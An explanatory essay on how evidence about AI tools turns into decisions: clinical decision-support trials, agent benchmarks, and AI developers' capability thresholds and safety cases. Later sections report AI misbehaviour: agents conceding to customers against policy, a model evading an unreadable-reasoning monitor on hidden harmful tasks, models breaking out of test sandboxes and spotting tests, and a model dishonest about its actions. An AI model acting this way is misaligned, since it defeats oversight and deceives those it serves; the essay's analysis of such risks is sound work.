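Suppose a hospital wants a tool that flags patients with headaches who may have bleeding in the brain. On an exam of 1,000 questions, 200 of which describe a bleed, the tool gets 95 percent right. That score alone doesn't tell the hospital how many bleeds the tool will miss. Let s be the share of bleeds it flags (its sensitivity), c the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone (its specificity), and π the share of patients who have a bleed:

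accuracy = π·s + (1 − π)·c

share of alarms that are correct = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)(1 − c))

On the exam, π is 20 percent. A tool would score 95 percent if s and c were both 95 percent, or if s were 80 percent and c were 98.75 percent. Suppose that 10,000 patients with headaches come to the hospital and 100 of them, or 1 percent, have a bleed. The last column shows a useless tool that never flags anyone, for comparison.

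| | Tool A (s = 95%, c = 95%) | Tool B (s = 80%, c = 98.75%) | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Bleeds missed, out of 100 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| False alarms | 495 | 124 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 16% | 39% | none raised |
| Accuracy in the hospital | 95.0% | 98.6% | 99.0% |

Tool A and Tool B have identical exam scores, but Tool B misses four times as many bleeds. Accuracy measured in the hospital would be even more misleading than the exam score, because it would rank Tool B first.

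These figures hold only if the tool works as well on patients as on exam questions. Suppose every exam question about a bleed mentions that the pain came on suddenly, but one in five patients with a bleed doesn't mention this. If Tool A catches 95 percent of the patients who mention it and 40 percent of those who don't, it will catch 84 of every 100 bleeds instead of 95.

The hospital's doctors might catch 85 of the 100 bleeds without any tool, so Tool A can help only with the other 15. Suppose it flags nine of these, and the doctors act on six of the nine alarms. Suppose also that, because the tool raises no alarm, they send home two patients whose bleeds they would otherwise have caught. The hospital then finds four more bleeds than it would without the tool, and its staff handle about 120 false alarms for each additional bleed.

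So before it can tell whether the tool would help, the hospital needs to know:

- how common the condition is among its own patients;
- how many real cases the tool catches, and how many other patients it flags;
- which cases the staff already catch without it;
- what the staff do when the tool raises an alarm, and when it doesn't.

The last two depend on people as much as on the model, and no examination of the model can supply them.

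### When advice has to pass through a person

The same problem arises when patients consult a model directly. Bean and colleagues (2025) concluded from a randomized Oxford study, in which members of the public used language models for medical decisions, that *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. A person may leave out an important symptom or fail to recognize good advice, and neither problem appears when a tester gives the model a complete case. In biology, too, novices using models sometimes did worse on written tests than the models alone.

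Some of the best evidence on what professionals do with a model's advice comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. In 2024, Penda gave them a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that commented on their notes when asked.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians then reviewed 1,469 of these records. The tool's advice matched local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, but 115 responses (7.8 percent) contained a recommendation that the reviewers considered potentially harmful, most often an inappropriate drug. Presumably a response can follow the guidelines overall and still include one bad suggestion.

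Clinical officers adopted the harmful advice, fully or partly, in 67 of the 115 cases, though follow-up found no patients harmed by it. In 118 cases, the tool removed a risk present in the officer's first notes. In another 548 the risk remained, even though the tool had at least mostly addressed the problems in 97 percent of all the records. A hospital that looked only at the quality of the advice would have missed how often staff followed it, whether it was good or harmful.

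### A randomized trial in live use

Penda later changed the tool so that it checked notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that in a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI partly credits Penda's efforts to explain the tool to its staff, and says that model performance is no longer the limiting factor.

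Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later reported a trial of an almost identical tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms.

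| Outcome | With the tool | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The last two rows come from a review of 2,000 visits and favor the tool. Computing also cost only about four US cents per patient. But better diagnoses and plans on paper did not produce a detectable improvement in patients' health. The main result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

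The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, which matches the adjusted figure. The adjustment matters because the researchers randomized clinicians, not patients, and the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics treat sicker people, the raw comparison would be misleading. Neither figure is strong enough to show a benefit or a harm.

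The tool's effect on patients also depended on how clinicians responded to it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, which flagged the most serious concerns, and judged 92 percent of the advice to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent, and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought these decisions were unjustified 72 percent of the time, a problem that a better model would not necessarily fix.

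*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the choice of outcome as a trade-off. An outcome like note quality is easier to trace to the model, while deaths matter far more to patients but have many other causes. Deaths are also rare in primary care. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, roughly 14 times as many as the trial enrolled. Until someone runs such a study, a clinic that adopts the tool has good evidence that its notes and plans will improve, but has to assume that patients will benefit as a result.

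### A favorable result from a Boston clinic

A smaller study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat directly with Google's AMIE before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses, and their doctors received a transcript and summary. Many of the authors work at Google.

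For the 98 patients who then attended their appointments, the researchers compared AMIE's suggestions with the final diagnosis in the patient's record eight weeks later. The final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion for 55 patients and was on its list of up to seven for 88. Physicians who didn't know which suggestions came from AMIE rated its lists of diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', and their safety ratings for the two sets of treatment plans didn't differ significantly. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had some advantages, since they could examine the patient and read AMIE's summary first.

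This is much better evidence about use than a score on MedQA, because the patients were real and described their own symptoms. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety. But with only 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be as high as 3 percent. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that counts of harmful medical answers support a claim that a system is ready for use only if the test covers the range of possible harms.

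The study deliberately covered a narrow range of patients. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and it accepted only people with a single main complaint who could use a computer. Two patients had to leave during the chat because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem rather than the reason they had given when they booked. A clinic that offered AMIE to everyone would see many more such patients. Also, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so in some of its apparent successes AMIE may only have agreed with a doctor's best guess.

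### Agents that pass the test and fail at the job

A high score can hide similar problems in office work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* examines τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can handle airline customer service. A simulated customer makes requests, and the agent must look up bookings and follow a written policy. The usual score is the share of tasks the agent completes in all five attempts, which suits a job where reliability matters.

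The researchers read the step-by-step logs of what 13 agents did and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the agents' average score from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, so the original benchmark had made the agents look less reliable than they were.

The corrected score still didn't show how well an agent kept to the airline's policy when customers pressed it. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushed for a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy didn't allow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline that chose between them by score could end up with the agent that gives in more often, and customers would soon learn to take advantage of it. The exact ratio is uncertain, since it comes from a few tasks and another language model judged the results.

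Rising scores can also conceal an obstacle that makes an agent useless for a particular job. The paper cites research in which web agents got stuck on pop-ups and on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's tasks involve a CAPTCHA the agent can never solve, and a new version improves from 60 to 90 percent on the other tasks. Its overall score rises from 54 to 81 percent, but its success rate stays at zero for a company whose suppliers all use CAPTCHAs.

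Evaluators can find such an obstacle in the logs after a few runs. They can also find harm in runs counted as successes. In one analysis the paper cites, web agents violated the policy they were supposed to follow in nearly 40 percent of the tasks they completed. The paper says organizations that use agents should help choose what evaluators look for, because they know best which failures they can't tolerate.

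### What a local test can settle

The World Health Organization recommends evaluating medical AI under local, real-world conditions before using it widely, as Agweyu and colleagues note in their review of the Kenyan records. In that review, the tool flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although this is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters. It also read "FGC", which the clinics use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Reviewing local records revealed both mistakes, which a general medical exam would probably miss.

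Local testing can start before anyone uses the tool. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 locally written cases with open-ended answers. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. A hospital could also run a tool in the background and compare its advice with what the staff decided. That would help with the first three figures on the list for the headache tool. To learn how staff respond to the advice, the hospital has to let some of them, preferably chosen at random, use the tool.

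Common errors will show up quickly in such a test, but rare ones may not. If 1 percent of patients with headaches have a bleed, a trial with 1,000 of them will include about ten bleeds. Even if the tool catches all ten, it could be missing as many as 26 percent of bleeds overall. The hospital could instead collect 300 past cases of bleeding, and a tool that caught all of them would probably be missing no more than 1 percent. But doctors wrote the notes for many of those cases after they had begun to suspect a bleed, so the cases may be easier than those of patients who have just walked in.

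A local result may not hold at another site, even within one organization. In July 2024, staff used Penda's tool in 29 percent of consultations at one clinic and 54 percent at another. A result also may not hold for the next version of the tool. The Boston researchers switched AMIE to a smaller, faster model after 50 conversations because the first had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality and may well have been right, but they tested each version in only about 50 conversations. None of these required a safety stop, yet the true rate of stops for either version could be nearly 6 percent.

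## How developers turn uncertain evidence into a decision

After 50 conversations without a safety stop, a clinic still has to decide whether it can accept a stop rate that might be as high as 6 percent. That decision depends on how much harm a bad conversation does and what patients lose without the tool, as well as the statistics. A developer with a possibly dangerous model faces the same kind of choice, usually with weaker evidence and more at stake.

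### A simple rule and what it leaves out

Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Let H be the harm to expect if it does and the developer releases it without restrictions, and let C be the cost of restricting it. The developer should restrict the model if:

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as the restriction, the cut-off is a 5 percent chance that the model is capable. After the laboratory model failed its test, that chance was 15 percent if the test was mediocre and 2 percent if it was good. The developer should therefore restrict the model if it failed the mediocre test and release it if it failed the good one.

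| Harm compared with the cost of restriction | Cut-off | With a doubt of 15% | With a doubt of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20% | Release | Release |
| 20 times | 5% | Restrict | Release |
| 100 times | 1% | Restrict | Restrict |

A better test changes the decision only if the ratio is between about 7 and 50. For a pathogen that could start a pandemic, the ratio might be 10,000, and the cut-off would be 0.01 percent. The laboratory test would have to detect 99.98 percent of capable models to get the doubt that low, and nobody could show that it does.

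The rule treats p as a known number, but experts often disagree about it. Suppose nine experts put the chance at 2 percent and a tenth puts it at 50 percent. If the cut-off is 5 percent, the average of 6.8 percent would justify a restriction, but the median of 2 percent would not. The rule doesn't specify how much weight to give the one worried expert, so the developer has to decide.

It also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. A company that restricts a model loses sales, but most of the harm from a weapon or a large cyberattack would fall on other people. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, its own cut-off rises from 5 to 50 percent. Restriction also burdens people outside the company, such as biologists whose harmless questions go unanswered.

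The most important omission is that developers rarely have only two options. Suppose unrestricted release of a capable model would do 100 units of harm and withholding any model costs 5. Safeguards cost 1 and prevent 80 percent of the harm. The expected costs are then:

| Chance the model is capable | Release openly | Release with safeguards | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 2% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 5 |
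| 15% | 15.0 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 30% | 30.0 | 7.0 | 5 |

Safeguards are now the best choice at both 2 and 15 percent, so people who disagree about the model can still agree on what to do. But if the safeguards prevented only 40 percent of the harm, their expected loss at 15 percent would be 10, and withholding the model would be better. The developer therefore needs evidence about how well the safeguards will work against attacks nobody has tried.

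### Claude Opus 4 and "could not rule out"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards it had never applied to a model. Its policy required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could give that much help. The model clearly beat its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

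Anthropic did not apply that standard literally. Doing so could justify restricting almost any model, because no test rules out a capability completely. Claude Sonnet 4 had also improved on Sonnet 3.7, but by less, and Anthropic judged that it was not near the threshold.

The decision also fits the rule because Anthropic limited the burden of its restrictions. Its main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected computing costs to rise moderately and the classifiers to block some harmless exchanges by mistake. It could exempt organizations it had vetted, and it could turn the safeguards off if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

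The classifiers did not have to block every piece of harmful information. Experts had told Anthropic that making such weapons takes a long time and many exchanges with a model, so a single fact like the formula for sarin would add little. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get around all the protections. Testers found a small number of potentially effective ones, and the company says it identified fixes. Its claim that the safeguards were good enough was still its own judgment about future attacks.

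### When a model passes the reassuring tests

Anthropic also had a threshold for autonomy, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. To make this easier to assess, Anthropic set score levels on shorter tasks. A model that scored below these levels surely couldn't do the job, but one that reached them might or might not be able to, since a researcher has to keep a project going for months.

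Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model roughly reached those levels in February 2026. The benchmarks could no longer provide reassurance, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the employees thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools. Some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, and an experimental scaffold had more than doubled its result on one test.

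Sixteen people who work with the model every day know things that a benchmark doesn't measure, but they are a small group of insiders. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, up to 17 percent of its staff might have answered differently. Technical teams wrote up the evidence, and another internal team criticized it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then decided that the model was below the threshold.

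Anthropic (2026) admitted in the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy that such assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developers' work, without waiting for a model to cross the threshold that required one. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. The new version calls for published safety goals and regular Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. This puts less weight on whether one model crosses a single threshold.

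Anthropic has kept the thresholds but changed their wording. In April 2026 it clarified that its threshold for AI research concerns a doubling in the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better. Anyone comparing decisions made about models before and after these changes has to check which definition applied.

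### Above one threshold and below the next

Anthropic's later decisions about chemical and biological weapons use two levels, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 is the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same result for Claude Opus 5.5 because that model had not overcome several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 (*System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, 2026).

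Anthropic treated uncertainty about the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds differently. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, and that it treats the stronger models as passing to be conservative. It was also uncertain about CB-2 but placed the models below that threshold. The difference is defensible if the doubt about CB-2 is much smaller, or if the safeguards for CB-2 would be much more burdensome. An outsider would need a stated probability to check this.

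In practice, Anthropic has made the distinction between the two levels less strict. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have wider safeguards that also restrict biology research with both harmful and beneficial uses, even though Anthropic places them below CB-2. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which are less capable, are on the same side of both thresholds but have only the narrower filters.

For Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests for this kind of risk. It reasoned that stronger models had not reached CB-2, so this one had not either. This approach saves experts a lot of time, and the conclusion is probably right in this case, but it assumes that a weaker model is weaker at everything relevant. However, Haiku 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences in one part of one test. Anthropic did have other evidence for its conclusion, because the model struggled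 to turn those predictions into new designs.

The models that followed in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, did not cross CB-2 either, according to thezvi's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which quotes from the system card. Anthropic had teams write research proposals with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no proposal has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

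thezvi agrees with the decision on CB-2 but wants Anthropic to explain what higher number would have changed it. This is a fair request. Time saved nearly doubled and the decision stayed the same, which makes sense if feasibility is what counts, but then readers need to know what feasibility score would count as a warning.

The commentary does dispute the decision on autonomy. The threshold is a doubling of the pace at which capabilities advance, and METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model with similar capabilities, and faster research may not advance capabilities equally fast. Anthropic could say that its best guess was below the threshold, but with estimates as high as 3, it would have a hard time ruling out that the threshold had been crossed, as the standard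 it used for Opus 4 would require.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies dangerous capabilities as High or, above that, Critical. The company has acted before it was sure a model had reached these levels. In December 2025, it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger safeguards (Vested Finance, *OpenAI slows Astra as cyber capabilities raise a new AI safety alarm*).

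On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that it did. In OpenAI's terms, this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

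Two days later OpenAI released Astra broadly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Crossing the threshold did not prevent release, but OpenAI could no longer base its case on the limits of the model's abilities and had to rely on its safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI believes, from retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That is useful evidence about one known attack, but attackers will also try different ones.

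OpenAI has also set different access rules for two models rated at the same level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI says this model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). "Critical" is evidently a wide category, and the rating alone isn't enough to predict who will get access to a model.

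Some release decisions have little to do with capability thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without asking users for permission, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A developer that tested only for dangerous skills would have had no reason to hold that model back.

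### Writing the argument down

A safety case requires the developer to state the reasoning behind a decision so that others can challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as specific to a given context. A safety case for a model that a company runs on its own computers for vetted customers therefore does not cover the same model once anyone can download it.

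The inability argument in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template starts with a main claim, identifies ways in which harm could come about, derives proxy tasks from them, specifies how to run the tests, and connects these to results. An invented case might look like this:

| Level | Claim | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk in this deployment | That everyone accepts this definition of "unacceptable" |
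| Risk models | Three kinds of attack cover the ones that matter | That the list is complete |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these exercises can't carry out those attacks | That every route to the attacks needs the skills tested |
| Test settings | The model had the tools and tokens an attacker would have | That nobody will find a much better set-up |
| Results | The model failed all 40 exercises | That it would fail similar ones too |

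The 40 failures are the only observations. Any broader conclusion drawn from them is an extrapolation, and even on similar exercises, the model's success rate could be as high as 7 percent.

Writing the assumptions out also shows how doubts add up. Suppose the developer is 90 percent sure of each of the four assumptions below the main claim, and that they are independent. The chance that all four hold is 66 percent. If any of them fails, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, though it may still be. If 30 percent of models whose safety arguments failed this way were dangerous, the remaining risk would be about 10 percent, twice the 5 percent cut-off. The developer would need to be about 96 percent sure of each assumption to get below the cut-off.

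A developer can reduce this problem by combining several lines of defense. The Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026 is organized as a list of claims about misalignment, meaning model behavior that the developers did not intend. One claim is that the company's models probably can't do much harm without anyone noticing. Others are that a severe hidden problem is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if there were one. If the first claim had a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and the safeguards had an independent 20 percent chance of failing, both would fail only 4 percent of the time.

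But the inability claim and the monitoring could fail together if a future model's written reasoning stopped reflecting what it was doing. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 almost never completed a hidden harmful task when an automated monitor could read its reasoning, but it succeeded 49 percent of the time on one test when the monitor could not.

One of the supporting claims in the Risk Report also extrapolates from Anthropic's experience with earlier models to new ones. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow, and its latest results show how such changes can complicate a claim about behavior. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that tempted models to break out of a deliberately weak test environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials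 or files from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. But the 5.2 models also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement may be limited to tests, and Anthropic says the suspicion makes real-world behavior harder to predict.

All these arguments concern finished models, but an agent can also do damage during training. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power,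 because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

OpenAI's first guidelines, as summarized in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, cover rewards for bad behavior, containment and monitoring. They recommend that developers track how often a model recognizes tests, set levels at which they would stop, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. Most of this is good practice for training rather than an argument that the risk is acceptable, and the guidelines do not cover deployment.

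### Who has to prove what

Two people can agree that the chance of a dangerous capability is somewhere between 2 and 15 percent and still disagree about what a developer should do before anyone narrows that range. One would restrict the model until the developer shows it is safe, while the other would release it unless someone shows it is dangerous.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have moved toward the first view. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted the decision, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας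 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The case for this view is that a developer can end a delay once it has better evidence, but can't undo a pandemic or take back published weights.

The objection is that restrictions do harm beyond reducing the developer's profits. Axios reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by organizations trying to fix their own security flaws. The same skills can help defenders find flaws that would otherwise remain open to attackers. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as highly severe.

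If a model can't find serious flaws, defenders lose little when it is restricted. If it can, both the harm and the benefit of releasing it openly are large. Suppose that a capable model released openly would enable 20 serious attacks a year and help defenders prevent 4. If p is the probability that the model is capable, open release would enable an expected 20p attacks and prevent 4p. Because p multiplies both numbers, it doesn't affect which is larger. Restricting the model is better however unlikely it is to be capable, as long as the other drawbacks of restricting it are small. If defenders would prevent 30 attacks instead, open release is better. In such cases, the decision depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more, so people who argue about whether the threshold has been crossed may be arguing about the wrong thing.

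Supporters of caution answer that developers can give defenders the model without giving it to everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations that work on security or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards than Fable. Such restricted access helps large firms more than volunteers who maintain free software. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers complained that the limits on OpenAI's access tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

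Safeguards can also be much broader than necessary. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, a large share of the earlier blocks probably did nothing for safety. One argument for starting with strict filters is that a company can loosen them later but can't recall dangerous advice, though this is convincing only if the company soon loosens the filters that prove too strict.

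Another complaint is that the people who make these decisions work for a company that loses money and time if the answer is yes. thezvi calls the marginal ones "a function of vibes", but adds that most of them are good.

Anthropic's defense is that it relied on judgment because its existing tests could no longer settle whether a model could replace a researcher. Opus 4.6 had already reached the levels set for short tasks, so applying a mechanical rule would have meant either concluding that it could replace a researcher, which none of the 16 employees believed, or using harder tests that did not yet exist. Expert judgment was also already part of biological testing. Three outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design, also tested the 5.2 models before release.

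This defense explains why Anthropic needs judgment, but not why its own executives should make the final decision, or why they shouldn't say beforehand what would change their minds. Anthropic has sometimes said this beforehand. It says a model able to substitute for its research staff would score about 85 percent on a test built from engineering problems those staff had solved, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent. The 85 percent figure is a judgment, but outsiders can see how close a model is to it and will notice if the company changes it. For expert ratings, Anthropic could likewise state what level of feasibility, from how many teams, would put a model above CB-2.

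InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to rely more on measurement, basing shared capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity leaves less room for opinion than a staff survey, but it is much less directly related to any particular harm, so someone still has to infer what a model with a given perplexity could do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.
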